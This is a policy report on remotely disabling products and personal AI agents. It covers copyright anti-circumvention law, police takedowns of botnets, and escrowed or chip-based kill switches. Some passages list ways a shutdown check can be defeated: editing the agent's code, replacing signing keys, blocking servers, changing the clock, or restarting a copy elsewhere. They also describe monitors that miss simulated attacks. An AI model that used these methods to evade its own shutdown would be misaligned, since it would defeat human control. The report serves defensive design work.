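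Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, forbids circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act, and the section also forbids supplying tools for circumvention. Appeals courts disagree about how far the ban goes. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage door openers, one court required a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another court found no such requirement in the statute. Under the second ruling, owners can break the law by unlocking a device even if they copy nothing.

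Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions. The current ones run from October 2024 to October 2027, and several could help the owner of a disabled product.

| What the exemption covers | What the owner may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phones, tablets, smart TVs, voice assistants and routers | Run other lawful software, and in most cases remove unwanted software | Ordinary desktop computers are outside it |
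| Cars, boats and farm vehicles | Diagnose, repair and lawfully modify them, and get at their operating data | Safety and emissions laws still apply |
| Other consumer devices | Diagnose, maintain and repair them | On game consoles, only repair of the disc drive |
| Medical devices and commercial food equipment | Diagnose, maintain and repair them | No general right to modify |
| Video games whose maker has closed the server that authorises play | Restore play on the owner's own machine | The owner must have a lawful copy |
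| Software security | Test for flaws in good faith | Research only |

Other exemptions allow people to switch a device to another phone network, use alternative materials in a 3D printer, read data from their own medical devices, and investigate suspected breaches of open-source licences. The rest concern film excerpts, accessibility, research that analyses large collections of text or film, and the preservation of films, software and games.

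These exemptions have gaps. "Repairing" a consumer device means restoring it to its original specifications or to later ones the maker has authorised. Someone who connects a dead Revolv hub to a new server could argue they are restoring it, but the original design relied on Nest's server. A Switch owner could not use the exemption to undo a ban. The exemptions also let owners bypass the lock but do not let anyone distribute a tool for it, so they mainly help people with the skill to do the work themselves.

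European law gives owners a firmer right. In *Top System* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag argues that the ruling doesn't protect Dragon Sector, because changing a stored setting didn't correct an error and so didn't require decompiling. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which setting to change without first studying the software.

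Whether an operator can legally remove a shutdown check from a personal agent depends largely on whether the program is open source. OpenClaw's licence lets operators change the code, so an operator who deletes the check from their own copy doesn't need an exemption from section 1201. A closed-source agent could protect the same check with encryption. If that agent ran on a desktop computer, it would fit poorly under the exemptions for phones and device repair, and an operator who removed a faulty check might be violating section 1201.

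### The law of electronic self-help

US law has long allowed lenders to repossess a car without going to court, as long as they don't breach the peace. That condition discourages repossession agents from breaking into garages or fighting with owners. It does much less to restrain a lender that disables the car from an office, because the lender and the owner never meet. Crootof cites the legal scholar Julie Cohen's argument that electronic self-help can be just as invasive without any violence, since the company is in effect reaching into the customer's home.

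The fullest attempt to regulate remote disabling was the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law for software contracts that a national body of state law commissioners approved in 1999. Section 816 originally let suppliers disable software remotely, which it called electronic self-help, under strict conditions. The customer had to agree separately to the clause that allowed it. The supplier had to give 15 days' notice to a person the customer had chosen, describe the breach, and name someone to contact about it. The supplier could not go ahead if it had reason to know that doing so would cause substantial injury to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest that affected people outside the dispute. A customer whose software was wrongly disabled could claim damages, which in some circumstances included knock-on losses that the contract had excluded.

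Many business customers and consumer groups still thought this was too generous to suppliers, and in 2002 the commissioners amended the section to prohibit electronic self-help. By then, only Virginia and Maryland had adopted the model law, both in 2000. Several other states passed laws to shield their residents from it.

UCITA's distinctions remain useful. It let a supplier end access to an online service after a serious breach without meeting the conditions of section 816. This separate treatment matches the difference between closing an account for a hosted model and disabling a program on the operator's own computer. UCITA also let suppliers build in automatic limits, such as stopping a program when the paid term ends, but it did not authorize them to keep customers from reaching their own information by other means. For an agent, that information would include the memory files.

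The American Law Institute is a private body, and US courts often follow its summaries of the law. Its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2010) is stricter. Under these principles, suppliers should not use "automated disablement" as a remedy for breach against consumers, or against anyone who got widely available software on standard terms, even if the contract allows it. In negotiated business contracts, suppliers may use it under conditions that include a conspicuous clause, notice and a reasonable chance to fix the breach. The principles are only recommendations, so courts may ignore them.

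If a rule like this applied to agents, it would cover more than debt collection. A home agent that harassed a stranger would normally break the vendor's terms of use, so a vendor that disabled it could also be enforcing its contract. A sensible rule would need an exception for protecting other people.

Crootof focuses mainly on what happens after a disabled product has hurt someone. An injured customer faces several obstacles in court. The contract usually authorises the interference, and it is unclear what duties the company owes. The company can also blame a later event. For example, if a car is disabled at an intersection and another car hits it, the company can blame the collision for the driver's injury.

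Crootof's *Accountability for the Internet of Torts* proposes that courts recognise a claim for a "service defect", making companies liable for harmfully withdrawing a service as they already are for selling a defective product. Companies sometimes have to involve the state before physically repossessing a product, and the same could be required before they disable one over a breach of contract, especially if an algorithm makes the decision. Suppliers could also owe duties of care and loyalty, like those of a doctor or lawyer, to people who rely on their services for safety. Crootof also argues that courts should weigh how foreseeable and serious the harm was, since disabling a pacemaker will almost certainly injure someone, while disabling a fitness tracker rarely does.

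By that test, most personal agents fall in the middle. An agent that sorts newsletters can stop without consequence, but a disabled person could go without medication if the agent that orders it stops. A vendor may not know which kind of agent it is disabling, so its duty of care should include asking operators about critical tasks in advance and letting them arrange a fallback.

Customers would bear part of the cost of limits on disabling. A lender that has to go to court before disabling a car may charge more or refuse risky borrowers, and a vendor that is liable for every badly timed cut-off may accept fewer agents. In the USASF case, the judge thought any saving on loans was tiny compared with the harm from wrongful disabling, repossession and charges. That judgment concerned unlawful practices, so it doesn't settle whether a lender that makes few mistakes should have the same power.

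### How far the comparison with agents goes

The strongest lesson from these cases is that a faulty data feed or a stolen password can stop thousands of agents, just as it stopped cars, including some whose operators have done nothing wrong. A vendor that can remotely disable home agents should limit how many one employee can stop in a day and require a second person's approval to exceed that limit. The agent should also display who disabled it and why, so that the operator doesn't waste time looking for a bug, as the Austin dealership at first looked for mechanical faults.

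A vendor can also disable a product but leave its essential functions running. Verizon kept emergency calls working on a phone it wanted off its network. A vendor could likewise block an agent from sending messages but let the operator read its memory, see its unfinished tasks and receive a warning about an unpaid bill. Gawronski's notes are a reason to protect the memory in particular, because a refund for the software would not replace what the operator had added.

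The Revolv and Moxie cases show a design problem for any remote switch. If an agent program must get permission from its vendor's server every day to keep running, every copy will stop working when the vendor goes bankrupt. If the program keeps running without a response, an operator can defeat the switch by blocking the server. The program could allow a few weeks without contact and then give the operator control of the switch, but a wrongdoer could wait that long too. For most agents, that risk seems smaller than the risk of the vendor failing.

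Advance notice is less suitable for agents. UCITA's 15 days made sense because a software company waiting for payment can usually wait two more weeks. An e-book also harms no one during its owner's dispute with Amazon. But an agent that is threatening someone can send hundreds of messages in 15 days, and the victim has no contract with the vendor and no part in the negotiation. When an agent is causing continuing harm to a stranger, it makes more sense to pause it immediately, notify the operator at the same time, and review the decision within days. The longer notice should remain for unpaid bills, licence disputes, discontinued products and capacity problems like those behind the vendor cut-offs of 2026.

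The protections that came out of these cases also tend not to cover third parties. One of the four exceptions in Amazon's settlement protects the consumer, the device and the network. A vendor bound by the same terms would normally need a court order to disable an agent that was harassing someone by email. UCITA did mention people outside the dispute, but only those whom the disabling itself might harm. Crootof's duty of loyalty could create the same problem, because it would stop companies from using a device's data to detect breaches of contract, or from disabling a device to punish its user. Those are good rules for a thermostat, but for an agent, the duty would need an exception for when the vendor has solid evidence that the user is harming someone else.

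Of these products, the Note7 is most like an agent in that its battery endangered people around the owner, yet thousands of owners kept the phone knowing it was dangerous. An operator who wants to keep harassing someone has a stronger motive to evade a shutdown and can do it more easily, by restarting a copy of the agent on another computer. A law against removing the lock would do little to stop someone who is already breaking the law, and it would leave an honest operator no lawful way to repair a wrongly disabled agent.

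## How do investigators disable harmful software on other people's computers?

Police forces have long dealt with software whose controllers want it to keep running. Since 2011 they have sent stop or delete commands to malware (software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer) on many thousands of private computers, usually without asking the owners first. Their methods come from incident response, the handling of break-ins to computer systems, which includes several jobs besides stopping the attack.

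### Containment, eradication and recovery

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines containment, eradication and recovery. Containment means preventing an incident from expanding, for instance by moving an infected computer to an isolated network. Eradication means removing whatever would let the attacker continue or return, such as malware, a breached account or an unrepaired flaw. Recovery means restoring the system to normal, often with clean backups and new passwords, and confirming that it works.

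If a malicious skill had taken over a home agent, pausing the agent would contain the attack. Deleting the skill and any scheduled jobs it had created would eradicate it, and the operator could then change the passwords and restart the agent. Containment can also have a time limit. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a workaround that may stay in place for two weeks, and a permanent solution.

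Responders try to preserve evidence before they stop harmful software. Cutting the power erases the computer's working memory, and deleting malware may delete the best record of how it got in. Without that record, responders can miss other infected machines, and a prosecutor may have no case. But Nelson and colleagues warn that an attacker may gain further access or break into other systems while responders watch, and they advise responders to consult their lawyers before deliberately delaying containment.

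The NIST guidance is for organisations that clean up their own systems or authorise someone else, such as an internet provider, to do it. Police who access a stranger's computer need authority from another source.

### Coreflood: a stop that lasted until the next restart

Coreflood infected Windows computers and recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, it had infected more than two million machines over nearly a decade. The machines formed a botnet, a network of infected computers that somebody controls remotely. Each regularly contacted a command-and-control server for instructions.

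In April 2011, prosecutors in Connecticut sued 13 unidentified defendants and seized five servers and 29 domain names used to control Coreflood, malware that collected passwords from infected computers. Seizing the servers would not have been enough, because copies of Coreflood kept collecting passwords when they got no response. The prosecutors also obtained a temporary restraining order that let them run substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, a substitute server sent Coreflood a command to stop running. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that a non-profit, the Internet Systems Consortium, ran the substitutes, and that its president described the government as wary of removing the malware altogether.

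The command did not delete anything. Coreflood started again whenever the computer did, asked for instructions and got the same answer.

The judge extended the arrangement two weeks later. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution normally requires a warrant and probable cause for a search or seizure, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) found that requirement impracticable here. It cited "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement, including "community caretaking", which covers work the police do to protect people. The court also considered the intrusion minimal. Its order let the government send the command only to computers reasonably believed to be in the United States. The government could not store or use anything an infected computer transmitted, apart from the machine's internet (IP) address, the network port and the time.

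The FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected customers and asked them to pass on a notice. It directly contacted organisations it could identify, including three airports, five banks and about twenty hospital or health care companies. Owners who wanted to keep Coreflood running could opt out.

FBI agent Neumiller (2011) told the court in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* that Coreflood could also uninstall itself on command and undo some of its changes to Windows without affecting the user's files. The FBI had tested this on computers it had infected for the purpose. Still, it sent the uninstall command only to identifiable victims who agreed in writing. By June it had sent about 19,000 such commands for 24 victims, none of whom reported any ill effects, according to Krebs on Security (2011). It had notified hundreds of others. Another agent thought it would be very difficult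 to get consent from every infected user, according to eWeek's *FBI Begins Disinfecting Coreflood from User PCs*.

The *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that ten days after the seizures, the number of daily requests from infected American computers had fallen by nearly 90%. Requests from abroad also fell by more than 75%, even though no foreign computer had received the stop command. Most of the decline in both groups probably happened because Coreflood could no longer update itself without its servers, which let antivirus companies catch up. Requests are also an imperfect measure of infections, because a computer that restarts three times in a day sends three requests.

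The stop command's clearer benefit was giving victims time. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, hospital staff could investigate and repair the damage without also having to stop ongoing data theft.

### Emotet: an update from the police

Emotet spread through spam and then installed other malware, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. In January 2021, police from several countries took over its servers. They identified about 1.6 million computers that seemed to have been infected since April 2020, more than 45,000 of them in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

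The police replaced the copy of Emotet on the servers with their own file, and the infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. The new file cut the computers off from Emotet's controllers at once but did not uninstall itself for three months. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) explains in SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* that the infection was no longer dangerous but investigators could still collect evidence from it. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analyzed the file, thought the delay would also give system administrators time to look for other infections.

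On 25 April the file removed Emotet from roughly a million remaining systems. According to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021), it cleared the registry entry (a Windows setting) that started the malware automatically, and stopped and deleted the malware's services. It did not remove any ransomware or password stealer that Emotet had already installed, so a computer could still be infected afterwards.

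Outsiders had trouble establishing some basic facts about the operation. The researcher who first described the uninstaller announced the wrong month for the removal, because the code counted months from zero. Two days after the removal, it was still unclear whether it had included American computers. Hasherezade and Segura point out that the US court papers were carefully worded to attribute the replacement of the files, on a server overseas, to foreign agents rather than the FBI. They think the reason was the legal difficulty of pushing code through a botnet, even with good intentions. Critics in Germany argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers, and called for a legal review.

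Owners of computers infected with Emotet were given less notice than those in the Coreflood case. The Dutch police set up a website where people could check whether Emotet's controllers had their email address, and the FBI alerted hosting companies and foreign authorities. Someone who never read about the operation could easily have had the police's file on their computer for three months without knowing.

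### Web shells and PlugX: deletion under a warrant

By 2021 the FBI had a clearer legal way to act on computers without their owners' consent. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge authorise remote searches of computers across the country, if someone has damaged them without authorisation and they are in five or more judicial districts. The FBI has used these warrants to delete malware, treating the deletion as a seizure.

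The first of the two operations involved Microsoft Exchange, a program that organisations use to run their own email. In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in it to install web shells, small scripts that let them control a server from outside. Microsoft published a fix on 2 March, and many owners cleaned up their servers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of the month. An FBI agent argued in the warrant application, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) made public, that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to act because the web shells had unusual names that made them hard to find and some owners lacked the skill to remove them.

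Before deleting the web shells, the FBI tested its deletion command on its own server and briefed an outside expert. It then entered each web shell with the hackers' password, copied it as evidence, and sent the command, which deleted the file at one exact location. The FBI asked to delay telling owners for up to 30 days because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the web shells before it could delete them. Afterwards it emailed the owners, or their internet providers if it had no contact details for them.

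The operation left servers vulnerable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021) acknowledges that the FBI did not repair the flaw in Exchange or look for anything else the hackers had installed. The FBI (2021) told companies that it had removed certain web shells from as many systems "as it was able to", which suggests that it missed some. However, a security analyst quoted in PortSwigger's *Malware-as-a-Service trailblazer finally zapped out of existence* had seen no reports of unexpected side effects.

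A hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a version of the PlugX spyware that spread through USB drives. The French police and Sekoia.io, a security company, had gained control of the server that sent it commands. This version already had a self-delete command, which the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* describes. On receiving the command, PlugX deletes the files it has created and the registry entries that start it, writes a small temporary script, and shuts itself down. The script then deletes the program, its folder and finally itself.

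The FBI tested the command and then sent it to US computers as they contacted the server. Each warrant lasted 14 days, and the FBI needed nine of them between August 2024 and January 2025 because computers that were off or offline could not receive the command. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* gives the total as about 4,258 US computers and networks. The FBI again delayed notice, then asked internet providers to tell the owners.

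The number of infected machines that the operations missed is unknown. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, more than ten times the number of computers the FBI reached, but IP addresses are an unreliable count of computers. Providers often reassign them, so one laptop can account for several, and an office full of computers may share one. The figures from ten other countries have the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports 59,475 clean-up commands sent to 5,539 addresses. The steps in the affidavit don't include cleaning USB drives, so an infected drive could bring PlugX back.

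| Operation | Authority | Scale | Notice to owners | What the command changed | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Civil court order, plus written consent for removal | Hundreds of thousands of computers in the botnet, removal for 24 victims | From providers or the FBI, during the operation | Stopped the program until the next restart | The malware itself, unless the owner agreed to removal |
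| Emotet, 2021 | Criminal procedure in Germany and other countries | About 1.6 million identified, about 1 million at the uninstall | Mainly public announcements | Cut off the controllers, then disabled the malware's start-up | Other malware |
| Exchange, 2021 | Rule 41 warrant | Hundreds of web shells | By email, after a delay | Copied and deleted one file per web shell | The original flaw and other malware |
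| PlugX, 2024–25 | Nine Rule 41 warrants | About 4,258 US computers and networks | From providers, after a delay | Deleted the malware and its start-up entries | Infected USB drives |

US investigators have moved from asking owners before deleting anything to telling them afterwards. The FBI's good record with small, tested commands makes this change easier to defend, but most of the evidence for that record comes from the FBI itself. Owners who have never heard of an operation are also unlikely to blame it for a fault on their computer and complain.

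### Quarantine by the internet provider

A provider can also contain an infection without sending a command to the infected machine. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested this on customers whose devices had Mirai, malware that hijacks home equipment such as cameras and routers to flood websites with traffic.

Researchers worked with a medium-sized internet provider to study 220 customers through observation and a randomised trial. In the trial, the provider put one group in a "walled garden", which restricted their internet connection and showed them a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. It only emailed a second group and did not notify a third. The researchers then used decoy devices and monitored unused internet addresses to see whether each customer's equipment was still trying to infect others.

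Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers' infections were gone. But 58% to 74% of infections also disappeared in the control group and in two other networks whose customers received no notice. Mirai is held in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it, and some people presumably did that by chance. Quarantine improved on doing nothing by roughly 18 to 34 percentage points, which is still a good result. The emails had no observable effect.

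Customers could remove Mirai without understanding the infection. In interviews, many said they had run antivirus software on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera. Only 5% of customers who had removed Mirai had another infection in the next five months. The researchers could not explain why the rate was so low when devices in their laboratory were reinfected within minutes.

Email is the obvious way to tell an operator that something is wrong, but it might work even less well for agents. An agent that sorts its operator's mail could archive the warning, and an attacker who controls the agent could make it delete the warning. A notice on the operator's phone, or a page that interrupts their browsing, would be harder to intercept.

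For a home agent, quarantine affects the whole household, as unplugging the router does. It works against Mirai because customers want their connection back and don't care about keeping Mirai. But an operator using an agent to harass someone could click through the quarantine page and continue, or connect the computer through a phone. Providers also have little incentive to offer quarantine widely, because they pay for the support calls while most of the benefit goes to other people.

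### Acting with no authority, and acting only by agreement

In 2017 someone calling themselves Janit0r, acting alone, began disabling insecure devices so that they could not join botnets. Janit0r's program, which the security company Radware named BrickerBot, logged in to routers, cameras and similar equipment with factory-set passwords, then overwrote their storage and cut their network connection. Janit0r claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices by the end of the year, but nobody could check the figure.

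BrickerBot prevented the devices it destroyed from attacking anyone, but many of them had done no harm yet, and their owners paid for replacements. That April, customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian provider, lost their internet service when malware disabled their modems. Reports linked the outage to BrickerBot. Janit0r could not know whether a particular modem was somebody's only connection to the outside world, and gave the owners no warning and no way to object. The FBI could have caused similar damage with a badly written command, but unlike Janit0r, it had to explain to a judge in advance exactly what the command would do.

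Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, made each one calculate a new list of domain names every day and check them for instructions. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which worked out the names in advance and registered or blocked them before the worm's author could use them. When a new version raised the number of possible names from 250 to 50,000 a day, the group needed help from domain registries around the world. It had no power to compel them, but it mostly succeeded in persuading them.

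The group kept the author from using the botnet, but it did not stop the worm from running or remove it from anyone's computer. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these had made no visible difference. Voluntary cooperation can evidently cut off a controller who needs the cooperating companies' services, but it works poorly when each owner has to act for the clean-up to succeed.

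### When somebody wants the software

These operations assume that the computers' owners did not choose to run the software. In the Coreflood case, the U.S. government described Coreflood as a program that owners "do not know about and never intended to have running". The authorities could therefore presume that almost every owner would have agreed to a stop if asked. Letting owners opt out did not hinder the operation, because hardly anyone wants a program that steals their passwords.

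Unlike a Coreflood victim, an agent's operator has usually installed the software on purpose and relies on it. Most operators would object to a stranger switching their agent off, and some would be right to. Coreflood victims who agreed to removal were accepting help, whereas an operator who has told an agent to harass someone is the person the shutdown is meant to restrain. Asking for that operator's consent, or letting them opt out, would allow them to continue the harassment. Any authority to stop the agent has to come from the harm to the victim and from a court or a law, as the section on government powers discusses.

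The legal grounds also fit personal agents poorly. The Coreflood injunction prohibited the defendants from running the program on computers they did not own, but an abusive operator normally runs the agent on their own machine. Rule 41's provision for damaged computers would not obviously apply either, because a program the operator chose to install has not damaged their computer without authorisation. The FBI would need another ground for a warrant.

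In all four operations, investigators used a channel that the malware's makers had built to control it. OpenClaw, by contrast, has no central server that controls every copy, so police who wanted to stop an agent running in someone's home would usually have to go through a company it depends on or enter the house. A government could require agent makers to add a control channel, but the police takeovers of Coreflood and PlugX show that outsiders can seize one.

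Malware is also easier to remove cleanly than an agent. The FBI could test one command and send it to thousands of machines because the copies of PlugX were alike and everything they had created was unwanted. An agent's folder contains the operator's notes, schedule and unfinished tasks alongside whatever is causing the harm, and no two folders are the same. Preserving evidence from an agent is also more intrusive, because the log of its work may contain years of private mail, whereas the copy of a web shell contained the hackers' code. None of the forty laws, standards and policies on AI that Perez surveyed gives a complete account of what must be preserved after a stop or when the system may start again.

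A hijacked agent is much closer to malware, though how close depends on what the operator chose to install. The attack on Cline put OpenClaw on the computers of people who never asked for it, so the Coreflood reasoning applies almost unchanged. Someone who installed an agent and then unknowingly added a malicious skill wants the agent but not the skill. Investigators could presume consent to removing the skill and the jobs it created, much as the FBI deleted a web shell and left the mail server running. They should not presume consent to deleting the agent. If the skill receives commands from an attacker's server, police who seize that server may be able to reach the skill through it, as they did with PlugX.

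An intruder who has the operator's passwords can use every part of the agent, so investigators may have no single piece to remove. Pausing the whole agent is then the nearest equivalent to the Coreflood command, and the operator can restart it after changing the passwords.

When investigators cannot tell whether an agent has been hijacked or is doing what its operator wants, pausing it and promptly notifying the operator can help them find out, because the operator's response gives them new evidence. A hijacking victim will probably welcome the warning and fix the problem. An operator who reads the warning and restarts the agent without changing anything can no longer plausibly claim ignorance.

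## Could an independent party hold the power to stop an agent?

Someone must be able to pause a suspicious agent before anyone can ask its operator for an explanation. The operator may be the one causing the harm, and a vendor has commercial interests. Escrowed shutdown gives this power to an independent party, which may use it only under agreed conditions. For example, an operator could let a digital-safety charity pause the agent if the operator has been out of contact for two days, or if a stranger shows that the agent keeps writing to them after they told it to stop.

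As of December 2026, no independent party appears to offer a way to stop personal agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes several stop mechanisms, all controlled by the company that supplies or runs the agents. At OpenAI, responders must pause a flagged agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, sells a product that lets a business halt one request, one agent or its whole account by blocking the credentials its agents need.

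### Three ways to hold the key

The simplest design has one trusted holder. The holder signs orders with a private key, which is a secret number, and the agent program stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Every few minutes the program checks the holder's server for an order addressed to its particular installation, and it pauses if it finds one with a valid signature. Each order needs a date or serial number so that nobody can reuse an old one. This design is quick and cheap, but one dishonest employee, or anyone with one stolen password, could misuse it.

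The second design splits the key among several holders. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among *n* people so that any *k* of them can recover it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The line *y* = 7 + 3*x* crosses the vertical axis at 7, and each holder gets one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on that line. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the secret where it crosses the axis. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

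A scheme that requires three of five holders uses a curve determined by three points, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*², where 7 is the secret. The five holders get the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The first three can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7, and any other three can do a similar calculation. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, because with ordinary whole numbers a share can rule out some possible secrets.

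Whoever reassembles a key this way has all of it and could use it again. A multisignature scheme avoids this problem by giving each holder a separate private key. The agent program pauses only when it receives an order that three of the five holders have signed.

The third design is a permit that lapses unless someone renews it. The agent program sends the holder a new random number, the holder signs it, and the program runs until the permit expires. The holder stops the agent by declining to sign the next number. An operator can defeat a stop order by blocking the holder's server, but if the operator blocks the server that issues permits, the agent stops when its current permit expires. Permits can also have one holder or several.

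| Design | What the operator's machine needs | If someone steals a key | If the holders go offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order, one holder | One public key and a regular check for orders | The thief can stop the agent | Nobody can stop it |
| Stop order, three of five | Five public keys and a rule that three must sign | Nothing, until the thief has three | A stop still works if three remain |
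| Expiring permit, one holder | A check that refuses to run the agent without a current permit | The thief can keep a banned agent running | The agent stops when its permit expires |

All three rely on code that runs on a computer the operator controls. OpenClaw's operators may edit its source code, so they could delete the check, replace the holders' public keys with their own, or move the workspace to a different agent program. Someone who can't program could ask a coding agent to make these changes. An operator could also try to extend a permit by turning back the computer's clock. An intruder who has taken over the whole computer can do the same, so a software check would not reliably stop a determined harasser or a skilled attacker.

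Giving an independent party this power would still be useful to an operator who wants it. If that operator died or fell ill, a friend or a professional with the key could pause the agent without going into the house.

Escrow can restrain an unwilling operator only if the check runs in software the operator can't change. For example, a mail company could agree to revoke an agent's access whenever three of five named holders sign an order. That would protect people only from what the agent does through that one account. Mail companies and shops could also require escrow before letting agents use their services, which would give operators a reason to leave the check in place.

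### How well three of five works

Suppose that over some period an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of the five holders, and that these risks are independent. The attacker must compromise at least three holders to misuse the switch. The chance of compromising exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², because there are ten ways to choose three holders from five. Adding the chances of compromising exactly four and all five gives a total of about 0.12%.

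If each holder has a 90% chance of being reachable in time, the same calculation gives a 99.1% chance that at least three can sign. With these probabilities, a single holder would have a 5% risk of misusing the key and a 90% chance of stopping the agent, so splitting the key makes misuse less likely and a timely stop more likely.

| Signatures needed out of five | Chance of misuse | Chance that a stop succeeds |
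|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

These figures depend heavily on the holders' risks being independent. Suppose all five holders use the same signing software, with a 2% chance of a flaw that lets an attacker into every copy. Even if each holder's total risk stays at 5%, with the rest coming from separate causes, the chance of misuse rises from 0.12% to about 2% because the flaw compromises all five at once. Similarly, if 3 percentage points of each holder's 10% downtime come from a cloud provider they all use, the chance of a successful stop falls from 99.1% to 96.7%.

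A shared jurisdiction has a similar effect. If three of the holders are in one country, a single court there could order all three to sign or forbid them from signing. Five organisations may provide little more protection than one if they share a government, a software supplier or a main funder.

A holder who can be reached may still decide not to sign. If each holder who answers is persuaded 80% of the time, the chance of a stop drops to 86%, assuming they decide independently. But in practice they would all see the same evidence and would tend to make the same mistake.

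That evidence may be limited. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, and the monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials. An outside party with the power to stop an agent would normally see much less of the agent's activity than its vendor does, and would depend on complaints.

People may also fail to act when the evidence is plain. In a February 2026 case that Perez describes, a man fell on an escalator at a Massachusetts station and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Key holders could each assume that another was handling a complaint, so an escrow agreement should specify who has to respond and how soon.

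With expiring permits, an agent stops when too few holders are reachable, instead of continuing to run. If three of five holders must sign each permit, the agent stops whenever three are unreachable, even if it has done nothing wrong. With daily permits and the same 90% availability, that would happen on 0.86% of days, or about three times a year. Three-day permits would prevent most of these accidental stops, but the holders might then have to wait up to three days for a harmful agent to stop.

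### Off-switches built into chips

Some researchers have proposed putting the permit check in the chip, because an operator can edit a program much more easily than a processor. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes "operating licences" for AI chips. A security module on the chip would stop it from running without a current licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. Knight (2024) explains in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* that an authority could then cut off access by refusing to issue a new licence.

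CNAS says that leading chips already contain many of the necessary parts, but that these need hardening before they can withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to do this.

If a chip relies on a single security module, an attacker also has only one part to break. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block performs a simple task that the chip can't do without, such as routing data, and has a counter that starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number and returns it as a licence, which raises the counter. Every operation lowers the counter by one, and at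 zero the block stops doing its task.

Petrie chose a permit that expires because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a smuggled chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet. The chip stores only a public key, so an attacker who takes it apart finds no secret to copy. To unlock the chip, the attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip.

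The weak points are then mostly outside the chip. A thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would be permanently useless, so the key needs backups in several places. Licences should last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop the chips, and in an emergency people could carry licences to them on storage devices. Petrie also acknowledges that a faulty block could stop legitimate work, that chip designers would have to cooperate, and that new hardware takes years to replace old.

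Chip makers have resisted. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not have kill switches or back doors and should not have them. He distinguished them from features like remote wiping on a phone, which are optional and controlled by the user. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, also opposed a milder idea, the location tracking in a US bill, the Chip Security Act, as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it. Their remark concerned tracking, so it doesn't show that Nvidia thinks an off-switch is practical.

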